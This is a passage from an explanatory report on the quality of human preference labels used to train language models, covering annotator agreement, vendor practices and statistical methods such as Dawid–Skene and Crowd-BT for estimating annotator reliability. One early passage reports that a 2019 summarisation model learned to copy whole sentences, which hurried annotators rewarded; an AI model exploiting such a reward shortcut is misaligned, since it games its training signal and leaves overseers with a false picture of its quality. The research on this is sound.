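Scale kept a record of each annotator's performance. A few trusted annotators first labelled a large set of items, and Scale used those on which several of them agreed as gold questions. It removed freelancers who did badly on them. The researchers later labelled a sample themselves to see how good the data was:

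| Who is compared | Happiest continuation | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

Random choices would agree 25% of the time. (The paper's main text gives the first row as agreement between researchers and annotators, but the detailed results in its appendix show that it is agreement between annotators.)

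On the summaries, annotators agreed with one another more than with the researchers. The margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be due to chance, but it could also come from a shared shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators looked mainly for copying. Annotators had instructions to penalise inaccurate summaries but none against copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Annotators still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts.

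Scale's gold questions were poorly suited to catching annotators who took shortcuts. The correct answers were those that trusted annotators agreed on, so a shortcut they shared would have counted as good work. The questions also came from the original model, so they could be told apart from the real ones once training had changed the model's style. Because the researchers collected labels while the model was training, some of a poor annotator's labels could reach the reward model before Scale noticed the problem.

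Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, report a second attempt by much of the same team. They again used Reddit posts, but they changed nearly everything about how they collected labels:

| | 2019 project | 2020 project |
|---|---|---|
| Source of annotators | Scale AI | Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge |
| Choice | Best of four | Better of two |
| Timing | During training, with fast turnaround | In large batches |
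| Preparation | Instructions and 50 to 100 examples | Paid training, with researchers explaining some of their own choices |
| Contact with researchers | Through the vendor | Chat room, office hours and some video calls |
| Weak annotators | Vendor removed them using gold questions | Researchers dismissed those who performed worst |
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |

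Annotators now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2019 ones, because guessing between two options succeeds half the time. A rough correction, similar to Cohen's kappa, is

$$\frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $p$ is the observed agreement and $k$ is the number of options. For the summaries, agreement between researchers was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, which suggests that the two tasks were about equally hard. Agreement between researchers and annotators rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The 77% comes from the type of comparison that researchers had labelled most often. For the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73%, or 0.46 after correction, which is still a large improvement.

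Some of that improvement came from how the researchers chose annotators. They kept people who agreed with them during training and later dismissed the weakest, so high agreement was partly a condition of employment. The new procedure also made it harder to compare two summaries carelessly, because annotators first had to write down what they understood from each one without seeing the original post.

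The paper thanks 36 contractors by name. Between 10 and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators with one another.

### What agreement with a researcher can show

Researchers who disagree with one another on 27% of pairs are an unreliable standard for judging anyone else. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, that a researcher identifies it with probability $r$ and an annotator with probability $a$, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability

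$$\frac{1 + (2a-1)(2r-1)}{2}$$

Two researchers who agree 73% of the time must each be right about 84% of the time, so an annotator who never made a mistake would match a researcher on only about 84% of pairs.

The formula also helps explain another of Stiennon and colleagues' results. On pairs with enough labels, replacing one annotator's choice with the majority choice of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. By the formula, an annotator who agrees with these researchers 72% of the time is right about 82% of the time. If three such annotators made independent mistakes, their majority choice would be right about 92% of the time and would match a researcher's on 78% of pairs. The observed 77% is very close to that, so the annotators probably didn't share many mistakes that the researchers avoided. The calculation can't detect mistakes that annotators and researchers shared.

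Agreement between researchers also improved with discussion. It ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, but the same researchers reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with one another, because they had settled what they were looking for.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing the labels of annotators with poorer agreement before training the reward model, and found that it didn't help.

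### Choosing people by test or by their writing

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening process. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these answers out of seven. Finally, candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

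The researchers selected annotators from anonymised results. They looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of six on the third, but applied these cutoffs flexibly. That was sensible, since a strict 75% cutoff might have excluded some of OpenAI's own researchers, judging by how often they had agreed in the summarisation project.

The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To check whether its results held for other people, OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and they agreed 77.3% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance doesn't easily explain the difference. This doesn't mean that screening made the labels worse, because OpenAI had selected people for noticing harmful content and agreeing with researchers, and neither guarantees agreement with other annotators.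 The two groups may also have judged different material under different instructions. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Anthropic used a much lighter selection process. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk who held the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gave to workers with strong records. They had also tried the general and international pools of workers, where spot checks suggested considerably lower quality, but they didn't study the difference systematically.

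Workers on Mechanical Turk held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept some as "select" workers, based mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than judgment. They vetted workers from Upwork in a similar way. The two platforms supplied about equal numbers of the 30 or so select workers, but those on Mechanical Turk, who were paid per task rather than per hour, produced at least 80% of the comparisons in a typical week.

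When so few people supply most of the labels, each person's habits have a larger effect on the dataset. If 20 people supply 80,000 of 100,000 labels, each contributes 4,000 on average, so one annotator who favors long answers could affect 4% of the dataset. In a pool of 1,000 equally active people, that annotator would affect 0.1%. Such a habit is also easier to find and correct in a small group, if someone checks for it.

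Bai and colleagues checked about 320 examples afterwards and found that annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. They call this poor compared with OpenAI's projects, but suspect the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Anthropic had mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so some of the disagreement probably reflects different standards, but some of it was error. For example, annotators often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking on them.

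Anthropic also asked workers to review one another's choices, and found the results misleading. Choosing between replies was harder in more sophisticated conversations, so workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. A reputation based on those scores would have counted against some of the workers Anthropic most wanted to keep. Workers' performance as reviewers also matched poorly with the researchers' opinions of their conversations. This casts some doubt on the guess that good writers make good judges, although the agreement scores were unreliable.

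Annotators still disagree when researchers know and train all of them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset to 33 students on a graduate computer science course. After an hour of training, two students judged each pair, choosing one reply or saying they had no preference. They made the same choice 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. Judging from the published totals, when both students picked a reply, they picked the same one about 72% of the time, almost exactly the rate among OpenAI's contractors.

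The students also scored each reply separately on another occasion. Their scores implied the same choice as their direct comparison only 60% of the time, again counting "no preference" as a choice. Dsouza and Kovatchev had deliberately left "quality" undefined, so these figures show how much judgments can differ when training doesn't settle what annotators should value.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

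Agreement rates from different projects are hard to compare because both the annotators and the tasks differ. Having two groups label the same items is more informative.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as an open dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, each with four labels. Two come from experts, meaning people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject, and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators also recorded how strong their preference was and which answer was more helpful, truthful and harmless. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 189 annotators, while *ResponseRank* reports 227. According to *Diverging Preferences*, all were recruited through Prolific and labelled an average of about 225 items each. By comparison, about 1,000 Scale AI workers labelled HelpSteer2, another open dataset, at about 75 items each.

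MultiPref has four labels per pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, so researchers can use the same pairs to measure how often experts agree with each other, how often crowdworkers agree with each other, and how often an expert agrees with a crowdworker. Recruiting everyone through one platform also removes one of the usual differences between groups. But MultiPref defines experts by qualification, so the expert group can include a chemist who has never labelled anything and exclude a crowdworker with years of accurate work. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show how an annotator's track record affects label quality.

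*ResponseRank* gives experts and crowdworkers equal weight, which hides the distinction between them. To imitate ordinary practice, it trains on one label drawn at random from the four and tests against the majority. It also leaves out ties, which make up 26% of the labels.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts and crowdworkers rated the support people gave in conversations about personal troubles. In 48% of the conversations where the typical expert found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed with each other in this way.

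The 48% overstates how often a crowdworker made this mistake, because it counts every conversation in which at least one of three crowdworkers did. If each crowdworker made the mistake 20% of the time, the figure would be nearly the same. The ratings were also of single replies, judged against criteria that experts may already have known well. Still, mistaking a dismissive reply for a kind one is a serious error in an annotator who helps train a chatbot, and attention checks wouldn't catch it.

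### Anonymous public votes

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, goes furthest towards anonymity. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains how it works. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters are unpaid, and the crowd is large and constantly changing.

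The platform's own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reports a check on 160 of these contests. Experts judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and used search engines to check facts. Voters agreed with the experts 72 to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other about 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for another. The paper attributes most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters who missed factual errors, and most of the disagreement among experts to prompts with no single correct answer.

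*VisionArena* (2024) made a similar comparison for models that answer questions about images, with doctoral students as the experts. In 100 contests, excluding ties, voters agreed with the experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. Under the same assumptions as before, the experts would have been right on about 87% of pairs and the voters on about 80%. With only 100 contests, the five-point gap between the agreement rates could be due to chance.

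Chatbot Arena's unpaid voters came surprisingly close to the experts. One reason may be that voters wrote the prompts and knew what they wanted, while the experts had to guess. Where voters fell short, time and instructions may explain the gap as much as ability does. The researchers told the experts to check facts, but voters get no such instruction.

Small errors in single votes also matter less when a leaderboard averages thousands of votes. In *VisionArena*, models' scores based on public votes correlated at 0.88 with their scores based on the experts' labels. This is reassuring if the votes are used to rank models, which takes only one score per model, but a reward model has to judge individual answers, including kinds that few people have voted on.

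*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes apathetic votes, cast by people with no reason to take care; adversarial votes, meant to promote a particular model; and arbitrary votes, cast between answers that are hard to tell apart. Because a single apathetic vote often looks the same as an arbitrary one, the paper suggests looking for apathetic users by comparing the model ranking implied by each person's votes with other people's rankings. It also suggests asking voters to explain their choices.

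The first suggestion requires the site to link each person's votes. It would work best for regular visitors, since five votes give little information about how someone ranks dozens of models. It could also lead the site to misclassify people with unusual taste as apathetic.

### Why identity is hard to separate from everything else

Developers who got to know their annotators usually did a good deal more for them:

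| Project | Who labelled | Pay | Training and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors, with the best kept throughout | Hourly | Paid training, regular feedback, dismissals |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors | Fair, according to 17 of 19 who answered a survey | Training, detailed instructions, chat room |
| Bai and colleagues | About 30 select workers | Well above California's minimum wage | Daily contact on Slack |
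| *Chatbot Arena* | Anonymous public | None | None |

If the contractors in the first three rows gave better labels than an anonymous pool, the reason could be their lasting identities or any of the other entries. Pay alone can affect who applies, how long they stay and how much they have to lose.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), which presents another dataset of human judgments, shows that annotators can have a strong financial reason to protect a good record. Its crowdworkers earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about 2 to 2.6 times the local average, and had eight-hour days, free weekends and regular social meetings. If they could otherwise have earned the local average of about $3.55, losing a 40-hour week of this work would have cost them between $139 and $222.

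Supervision can change the results just as much when the annotators stay the same. For *BeaverTails* (2023), 70 full-time crowdworkers judged whether answers were harmful. At first they and the researchers often disagreed about what "harmless" meant, for example when a reply to a harmful question was wrong or when the topic was gun control. The researchers decided their criteria were too simple and changed them, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. They also inspected batches and accepted only those with at least 90% agreement. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

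That gain is larger than the gap between voters and experts in either arena study, and the annotators were full-time workers from the start. Practice may have contributed. The annotators may also have learned what the researchers would accept, which could raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment.

Gains from training still depend partly on annotators having a lasting identity, because a developer can't train someone who never comes back. Subtracting the effect of training would therefore understate the value of keeping annotators.

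None of these projects isolated the effect of a work history. To do that, a developer would have to give two randomly chosen groups the same pay, training and items, and tell only one group that its results would carry over to later projects.

### Buying labels from vendors

Far less is public about the work of the vendors that now supply most preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a frank account from the customer's side. Good annotators are scarce, so vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and a new customer may have trouble getting data quickly. Some vendors have delivered what they agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Others have falsely advertised companies as their customers.

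Scheduling also makes it harder to keep the same annotators. Vendors assign annotators to projects weeks or months ahead, and customers have to book work in mathematics or coding well in advance. A developer that pauses to fix its model may find that the annotators it has just trained are busy elsewhere. The contract continues during the pause, so teams sometimes have to keep collecting labels for a model they have lost confidence in. The textbook estimates that developers spend millions of dollars on data that is never used in a finished model, and treats this as a normal cost of the work.

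A vendor's internal scores may be the best evidence on whether experienced annotators give better labels, but outsiders rarely see them. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that Scale's customers didn't see the details of how it found good workers and discarded data from poor ones. Without those details, a developer can't tell whether its annotators are improving or the vendor is replacing them.

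Developers have also become less open. OpenAI's papers from 2020 and 2022 included agreement rates, excerpts from the instructions and surveys of the annotators. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no developer had released all of the human preference data for an open model along with the methods used to collect it. Vendors' default contract terms often forbid customers to publish the data they buy. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences released for models come from Nvidia's HelpSteer series.

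## Estimating an annotator's reliability from past labels

A developer that can't see its vendor's annotator scores can calculate its own if the vendor leaves a permanent worker ID on every label. The developer also needs something to compare each annotator's labels with.

### Counting gold questions

Gold questions are the obvious choice, but they separate annotators slowly. Suppose one annotator would get 80% of them right in the long run and another 70%. For a standard statistical test to tell the two apart, each has to answer about

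$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3\,]}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

gold questions. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when two annotators are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If one pair in 20 is a gold question, each annotator has to label 5,800 pairs first. MultiPref's annotators averaged about 225 items each, so at that rate they would have seen 11 gold questions.

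Coarser distinctions take fewer questions. By the same formula, 36 questions are enough to tell an 80% annotator from someone flipping a coin. Comparing the 80% annotator with a fixed standard of 70% takes about 150, fewer than comparing them with a 70% annotator, because only one of the two figures is uncertain. Gold questions are therefore a practical way to find people who aren't trying, but ranking the people who are takes many more of them.

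Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If 10% of the gold answers are wrong, the better annotator appears to be 74% accurate and the other 66%, and the number of questions needed rises to about 510. Such mistakes are most likely on close calls. A company could instead have experts recheck ordinary labels. But Liu and colleagues point out that if it can afford to do this for hundreds of labels per annotator, it could simply pay the experts to do the labelling, and would then need a way to assess the experts.

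### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. They were concerned with medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things.

The method works because accurate people agree with one another more often than inaccurate people do. Let $a_j$ be the accuracy of annotator $j$, and let $c_j = 2a_j - 1$, so that a coin flipper has a $c$ of 0 and a perfect annotator has a $c$ of 1. If annotators $j$ and $k$ make their mistakes independently and agree on a share $A_{jk}$ of pairs, then

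$$2A_{jk} - 1 = c_j c_k$$

Three annotators provide three of these equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies without knowing any correct answers. Two annotators would provide only one equation for two unknowns. Suppose the first annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. The left-hand sides are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so $c_1$ is $\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04}$, or 0.8. This makes the first annotator 90% accurate and the others 60%.

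In real datasets, many annotators label irregularly overlapping sets of items. The Dawid–Skene algorithm handles this by repeatedly refining its estimates. It describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each correct label. With two possible labels, the matrix has two free numbers: how often the annotator picks A when A is better, and how often they pick B when B is better. Allowing ties as a third label raises this to six. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) also describes a "one-coin" version, which gives each annotator a single accuracy for all labels and so needs less data.

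The algorithm has four steps:

1. Guess the true labels. The share of votes is a common starting point, so if two of three annotators chose B, the first guess is a 67% chance that B is better.
2. Use these guesses to estimate every annotator's confusion matrix. If someone chose A on three pairs where the current chance that A is better is 90%, 60% and 30%, those choices count as 1.8 correct labels and 1.2 errors. The algorithm also updates its estimate of how often each answer is better overall.
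3. Use the new matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In symbols, let $z_i$ be the true label of pair $i$, $y_{ij}$ the label that annotator $j$ gave it, $\pi_k$ the overall frequency of true label $k$, and $\theta^{(j)}_{k,l}$ the probability that annotator $j$ reports $l$ when the truth is $k$. The second step, summing over the pairs that annotator $j$ labelled, is

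$$\theta^{(j)}_{k,l} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} P(z_i = k)}{\sum_i P(z_i = k)}$$

and the third is Bayes' rule:

$$P(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

This kind of alternation is called expectation–maximisation, or EM. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure" in their abstract. Each round's estimates fit the observed labels at least as well as the previous round's, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

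### When one annotator outvotes two

Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 picks A, two with a reliability of 0.6 pick B, and the two answers were equally likely to be better beforehand. If A is better, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore

$$\frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 80\%$$

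although the majority chose B. Each vote in effect has a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is 2.20 for the reliable annotator and 0.41 for each of the others. It would take six of them to outvote the first.

Adding up accuracies would miss this, because B would win by 1.2 to 0.9. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares several ways of combining votes in a simulation. With three, five or seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. A rule that gave each annotator one overall weight barely improved on the majority vote, and with three votes it gave identical results. Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points when none of the simulated annotators was adversarial. The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, as the algorithm assumes, so the gains would probably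 be smaller with real annotators.

A confusion matrix can also provide more information about a biased annotator's labels than a single accuracy figure can. For example, an annotator might always pick the longer answer when it is better, but pick the shorter answer only 40% of the time when that one is better. If long and short answers are better equally often, this annotator is 70% accurate. Their votes for short answers are always right, but their votes for long answers are right only 62.5% of the time. To use this, the developer has to record whether the annotator chose the longer or shorter answer. Recording only "left" or "right" would hide the bias, because long answers appear on both sides.

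Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, applied Dawid–Skene to labels of word meanings. They paid 228 Mechanical Turk workers to choose which dictionary sense of a word each sentence used, for 45 words with about 1,000 sentences each, and collected up to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, the algorithm gave 80% of sentences a label with a probability above 99%.

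Trained college students had already labelled most of the same sentences. Passonneau and Carpenter found no evidence that a student's label carried more information than a Mechanical Turk worker's, and both groups varied widely. The final labels from Mechanical Turk cost about $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels. However, the workers were experienced, since each needed a 98% approval rate and 20,000 completed tasks.

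Few preference datasets have close to 25 labels per item, and many pairs have only one, which gives the algorithm no agreement to work with. A developer can send some pairs to several people, as Stiennon and colleagues did. A developer can also treat a trained classifier as an extra annotator who has labelled every item, as *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes. A reward model could fill this role for preference labels, but if it learned from the same annotators, an annotator's agreement with it would partly measure how typical their labels are.

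### Reliability and rankings together

Dawid–Skene treats each pair as a separate question, so it can't use the fact that an answer which beat a strong rival will probably beat a weak one. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added annotator reliability to the Bradley–Terry formula to make use of this. In their model, Crowd-BT, annotator $k$ reports the true preference with probability $\eta_k$ and the reverse otherwise. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

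$$P(A \succ_k B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + (1 - \eta_k)\,\sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

When $\eta_k$ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. When it is 0.5, the probability is always 50%, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the scores. When it is 0, Crowd-BT reverses every label the annotator gives. Fitting alternates between finding the best scores for the current reliabilities and the best reliabilities for the current scores.

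When two answers have nearly equal scores, the probability is close to 50% whatever the annotator's reliability, so the label gives almost no information about the annotator. Labels give the most information when the scores are far apart, because the probability is then close to $\eta_k$.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who compared 400 pairs of objects, with ten people judging each pair. They then measured how often the estimated scores put two objects in the right order:

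| Average reliability | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT starting from five gold pairs per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |

The last row shows an ambiguity in any method based on agreement. If everyone's accuracy were reversed, with 90% becoming 10%, people would agree exactly as often as before. Crowd-BT normally starts by assuming that everyone is right, so when most annotators are usually wrong, it produces a reversed ranking. Five gold pairs per annotator were enough to show which direction the ranking should go, though they are far too few to rank annotators.

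The benefit was small on real data. Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 comparisons from 624 people, who judged which of two documents was harder to read. The ordinary model put 68% of document pairs in the right order, and Crowd-BT put 70%. Most annotators on this task were good, which left little to correct. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfect, but each annotator had made only about 20 comparisons, too few to support that conclusion.

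Chen and colleagues also used the estimates to decide which annotator to ask next. In a simulation, choosing the comparison expected to give the most information about the ranking raised accuracy quickly at first, but accuracy later fell because unreliable annotators received too many pairs. Using some comparisons to test annotators gave better results in the long run.

Crowd-BT needs objects that appear in several comparisons, but a chatbot's answer often appears in only one. A developer can solve this by using a reward model's scores instead of a separate score for each answer, because a reward model can apply what it learns from one answer to others.

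### Users who write their own questions

These methods don't work well for people who compare answers while using a chatbot. Users ask their own questions, so nobody else labels the same pair, and the company can't easily insert gold questions or repeat an item. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two answers with models of unequal strength. A user who reads both answers should favour the stronger model, while one who clicks at random will choose each model about half the time.

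Let $\mu$ be the probability that people prefer the stronger model's answer when they judge carefully. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness $\eta$ between 0, for random clicking, and 1, for full attention. The probability that the user chooses the stronger model is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it about 55% of the time. A user who picks it in 31 of 50 comparisons, or 62%, has an estimated attentiveness of $(0.62 - 0.5)/(0.74 - 0.5) = 0.5$. The calculation uses only the user's choices of model, not the questions or answers.

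With only 50 comparisons, that estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so Cai and Li also use information about users as a group. Their version of EM starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. It works out which levels are plausible for each user given their choices, uses the results to revise the distribution, and repeats. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of users and comparisons grow, provided $\mu$ is known. In simulations with 200 users and 50 comparisons each, the estimates were off by 12 to 20%. With 800 users and 200 comparisons each, they were off by about 0.5%.

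To test whether filtering helps, Cai and Li simulated 400 users whose choices followed an existing reward model's scores when they were attentive and were random when they were careless. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained language models on their labels using direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the trained model outscored its original version, with all labels and after filtering.

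| Model and source of prompts | One user in five mostly careless | Attentiveness varies widely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, UltraFeedback | 63% → 67% | 58% → 64% |
| Qwen 7B, HelpSteer3 | 67% → 73% | 67% → 68% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 52% → 56% | 51% → 52% |
| Llama 8B, HelpSteer3 | 58% → 66% | 56% → 60% |

Filtering helped in all eight cases, by one to eight points, although it discarded a fifth of the users. Stricter filtering worked better when more users were careless, but removing too many left too little data.

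The difference between the two models also affects how well filtering works. When both answers came from the same model, filtering by estimated attentiveness left the win rate at 59%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness, which a real company cannot observe, would have raised it to 67%. With $\mu$ at 74% or 98%, filtering by estimated attentiveness raised the win rate to 64%. A very wide gap makes careless users easier to spot, but the weaker answers may then be too poor for the trained model to learn much from them.

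The method also can't distinguish between some combinations of $\mu$ and attentiveness. Suppose users choose the stronger model 60% of the time. This could mean that $\mu$ is 60% and everyone is fully attentive, or that the stronger model's answer is always better, so $\mu$ is 100%, and everyone has an attentiveness of only 0.2. Both explanations predict the same clicks, so collecting more of them can't show which is right.

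Cai and Li suggest ruling out implausible values of $\mu$ in advance, or having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate it. With 40 expert labels and a true $\mu$ of 74%, the estimate could plausibly fall between 60% and 88%. The user who chose the stronger model 62% of the time could then appear fully attentive or only about a third attentive, depending on the estimate.

Ranking users is much easier, because changing $\mu$ rescales everyone's estimated attentiveness by the same factor, so their order stays the same. In Cai and Li's simulations, knowing $\mu$ exactly made little difference to how well the method identified the most attentive half of users. A company can therefore rank its users by attentiveness without learning whether any of them are attentive enough.

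The filtering results are encouraging but come from favourable conditions. The simulated users all had the same preferences, which came from the reward model that was also used to evaluate the trained models. Real careless users may have habits, such as always picking the longer answer, and this would make them look attentive if the stronger model usually writes longer answers. The method also assumes that users ask similar kinds of questions. A programmer could look careless because the two models are equally good at code.

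### How good annotators get bad scores

A short record can mislead even when it comes from gold questions, because an annotator who is only 70% accurate will sometimes get 18 of 20 right. If the annotator who outvoted two others seemed 90% accurate but was really 70% accurate, the chance that A is the better answer would be 51%, not 80%.

Developers can correct for short records by pulling extreme scores towards the average. If annotators' accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, an annotator who labels 18 of 20 items correctly should be given an estimated accuracy of only about 78%. In the model by Tarable and colleagues, rough estimates helped with assigning tasks, but results worsened quickly when inaccurate estimates were used to weight votes. They also found that sorting workers into a few broad classes captured most of the benefit, so a developer with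 short records should probably use broad classes too.

Annotators can also score badly because they received harder pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the share of correct labels as depending on both the annotator's ability and the difference between the answers. One version sets the probability of a correct choice at $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $\beta$ is ability and $d$ is the gap in quality. An annotator with an ability of 1 is then right 60% of the time on pairs with a gap of 0.4, while one with half that ability is right 82% of the time on pairs with a gap of 3.

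The GLAD algorithm tries to separate annotator ability from item difficulty by estimating an ability for each annotator and a difficulty for each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula, which likewise applies $\sigma$ to ability multiplied by how easy the item is. But estimating more quantities from the same labels makes each estimate less certain. *GPM* (2020) cites comparisons on several crowdsourced datasets in which Dawid–Skene was generally more reliable than GLAD, even though it ignores difficulty. When annotators are interchangeable, assigning pairs at random is a simpler solution. This isn't possible when specialists get the hard questions, or when annotators create their own, as Anthropic's workers did by choosing what to talk about.

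Shared mistakes do more damage, because every method that relies on agreement counts them as evidence of accuracy. In the earlier example, two annotators always chose the longer answer and were 60% accurate, while a third checked the facts and was 90% accurate. The first two agreed with each other on every pair and with the third on half of them. With those agreement rates, the equations for three annotators give the first two an estimated accuracy of 100% and the fact-checker 50%, the same as random guessing.

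Estimates are also overconfident when annotators share some of their mistakes. If three annotators who are each 80% accurate independently give the same label, it has a 98% chance of being right, but the chance is only 80% if they always make the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter's very high probabilities also depend on annotators making mistakes independently. Gold questions offer some protection, but only if they include cases where a common shortcut fails, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is correct when many annotators simply pick the longer one.

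An annotator with a consistent minority view can get a low reliability score without making any mistakes. Suppose most annotators like thorough answers and a minority likes brief ones. The two groups prefer the same answer on half of the pairs and opposite answers on the rest, and each annotator picks the answer their group prefers 95% of the time. A member of the minority would match the majority's preference on half of the pairs. Dawid–Skene would give that person's labels no weight, although they would repeat about 90% of their choices if asked again.

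If the groups disagreed on every pair, Crowd-BT would reverse the minority's labels, counting each vote for a brief answer as a vote for a thorough one. Chen and colleagues describe the people whose labels it reverses as malicious or poorly informed. But Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of deliberately wrong labels in any dataset they had collected, so a developer should consider a difference in taste before assuming bad faith.

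Comparing annotators with an expert doesn't solve the problem. If an expert would choose answer A 70% of the time and a careful annotator with different taste would choose it 30% of the time, they agree on 42% of such pairs, while someone flipping a coin would agree with the expert on 50%. Cai and Li's method has the same weakness. A user who picks the weaker model 65% of the time, perhaps because it is less wordy, gets an attentiveness of zero because the scale can't represent a steady preference for the weaker model.

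Disagreement can also mean that the task is badly defined. In Passonneau and Carpenter's study, the students and the workers assigned different senses to "meet" in 19% of sentences. The next version of the dictionary dropped the sense the workers had favoured.

A developer can distinguish most of these cases by combining several measures. An annotator who fails factual gold questions and contradicts their own earlier choices is probably careless. One who passes the factual questions and repeats their choices but often disagrees with colleagues probably has different taste. Whether to keep that annotator's labels depends on whose preferences the reward model should represent.

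## Following the same annotators over time

A reliability estimate helps a developer only if the annotator is about as reliable on the next batch as on the last one. Annotators tire, find shortcuts, learn the task and change their minds, and any of these could make an old estimate misleading. Several studies have followed the same annotators for weeks or months to see how much their accuracy and answers change.

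### Steady accuracy on simple tasks

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers produced over three to nine months in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. The busiest fifth of workers did about 90% of the tasks. Among those writing descriptions, the busiest 1% each worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days, on average.

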